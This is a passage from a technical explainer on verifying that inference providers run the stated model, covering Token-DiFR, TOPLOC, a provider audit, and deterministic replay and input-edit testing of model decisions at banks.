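Replay only detects changes since the first recording, so it can't show whether the provider was running the wrong model from the start. If the model is open-weight, the user can check for this by feeding the prompt and the provider's answer through a trusted copy in a single pass and seeing whether the copy would have picked each token. This is much faster than generating the answer again, because the copy processes all the tokens in parallel.

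If both sides use the same batch-invariant software and hardware, the user can simply require exact equality. Different hardware produces small rounding differences, so Karvonen and colleagues score how far each token is from the expected one. Their method, Token-DiFR, also works for sampled text if the provider reveals the seed and how it generates the noise. With zᵢ for the logit of token i, εᵢ for the noise that the seed produces and T for the temperature, the score is

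δ = max over i of (zᵢ + T · εᵢ) − (z_claimed + T · ε_claimed)

Suppose T = 1 and the trusted copy's two highest totals are 2.4 for "Sydney" and 2.1 for "Canberra". If the provider returned "Sydney", δ is 0. If it returned "Canberra", δ is 0.3. At temperature zero the noise term disappears, so the user needs no seed. The method averages scores over many tokens, capping very large ones so that a few odd tokens don't dominate.

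More than 98% of tokens matched when the provider and user both ran the correct model, but more than 95% often matched even when the provider's set-up was slightly wrong, so detecting an error requires many tokens. With 300 tokens, 4-bit quantisation, a common way to save memory by storing each of the model's weights in 4 bits, could be detected with an AUROC above 0.999. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens. When the correct runs came from several types of hardware, the standard score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on one Qwen model, even with 10,000 tokens.

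A simpler check measures only how probable the provider's tokens are under the trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues got a quantised model to pass this check by adjusting its temperature until its average score matched the correct model's. Token-DiFR still detected the quantised model, because a fixed seed leaves the provider almost no choice of tokens.

In November 2025 the group audited five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, sending each 2,000 prompts at temperature zero. Groq's outputs were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's resembled its advertised 8-bit version. Outputs from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format with an older standing instruction, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that a company's set-up differs from the user's reference, but not necessarily that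 its answers are worse.

A dishonest provider could also pass this audit by running the correct model only for requests at temperature zero. Users can't recompute the outputs of a closed model because they don't have its weights, but its provider can still use the method to check its own servers.

Activations give stronger evidence per token, but the provider has to record and send them. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest activations of the last layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding disturbs large values least. A polynomial that passes through all 128 points stores them in 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations of 32 tokens. The user recomputes the activations and compares them with the record. Each floating-point number has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The check fails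 if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

At most 28 exponents differed when the same model ran on different processors and software, compared with at least 67 when the prompt changed and at least 125 when the model changed. The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues warn that the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic is small and that slight fine-tuning is harder to detect. A provider could also pass the check by generating the text with a cheap model and running the stated model over it only to produce the activations. Token-DiFR checks whether the stated model chose the words, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining it with an activation check where the stakes are high.

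### Changing one part of the input

Operators replay a fixed prompt to test for changes in the system. They can also keep the system fixed and change one part of the prompt. If serving is deterministic, any difference in the output is due to that edit.

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide whether to clear a payment or escalate it to a person, and wants to know why the model escalated a £9,800 payment to a new payee with the note "urgent". In this invented example, the last column shows the logit of "escalate" minus the logit of "clear".

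| Input | Decision | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Escalate | 1.2 |
| Amount changed to £4,900 | Escalate | 0.9 |
| New payee changed to a known one | Escalate | 0.4 |
| Note changed from "urgent" to "invoice" | Clear | −0.6 |
| Extra space after the amount | Escalate | 1.1 |

Changing the note reverses the decision, so the note made the difference in this case. The payee also had a substantial influence, which is visible in the gap but not in the text alone. If the effects add up, changing both the amount and the payee would leave a gap of only 0.1. Editing one part at a time can miss such combinations. If either of two facts is enough for the model to escalate, removing only one of them changes nothing.

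The extra space is a control. Adding it shouldn't matter, but it moved the gap by 0.1, so the operator should not read much into other shifts of that size. If the original decision had been a near-tie, the space might have reversed it, and the bank could have mistaken sensitivity to formatting for a reason for the decision. The result also applies only to this payment, so the bank has to make the same edit in many payments to find out whether the word "urgent" generally leads to escalation.

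If the edit lowers the probability of escalation from 60% to 40%, the bank needs about 95 sampled runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With deterministic decoding, it needs only one run of each. However, an edit that lowers the probability from 90% to 60% doesn't change the greedy decision, so the bank would need the log-probabilities to detect the change.

### Replay in financial work

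A bank may have to explain a decision months after the model made it. Replaying the recorded input can confirm that the recorded system produces the recorded decision, but only if the bank has kept that system. With an open-weight model, the bank can do this by storing the weights, software and prompts. The provider of a hosted model may have retired the version the bank used, in which case the bank has only its records.

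Tasks with many steps are harder to reproduce. If each step an agent takes has a 99% chance of repeating exactly, a task of 20 steps repeats in full only 82% of the time. The bank can find where a difference begins by replaying each step separately, giving the model the recorded results of the earlier steps. It can also compare the decision, the amounts and the cited documents separately from the wording, because a reworded explanation usually matters less than a different decision.

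Repeatability is a poor guide to accuracy. The Qwen 3 8B judge, for example, gave highly repeatable verdicts that were often wrong. Suppose one model reproduces all its decisions and gets 80% right, while another reproduces 95% and gets 92% right. A bank that selects models on replay results alone would choose the first and get two and a half times as many wrong decisions. It should measure accuracy on labelled cases first, then try to make the more accurate model repeatable with batch-invariant serving.
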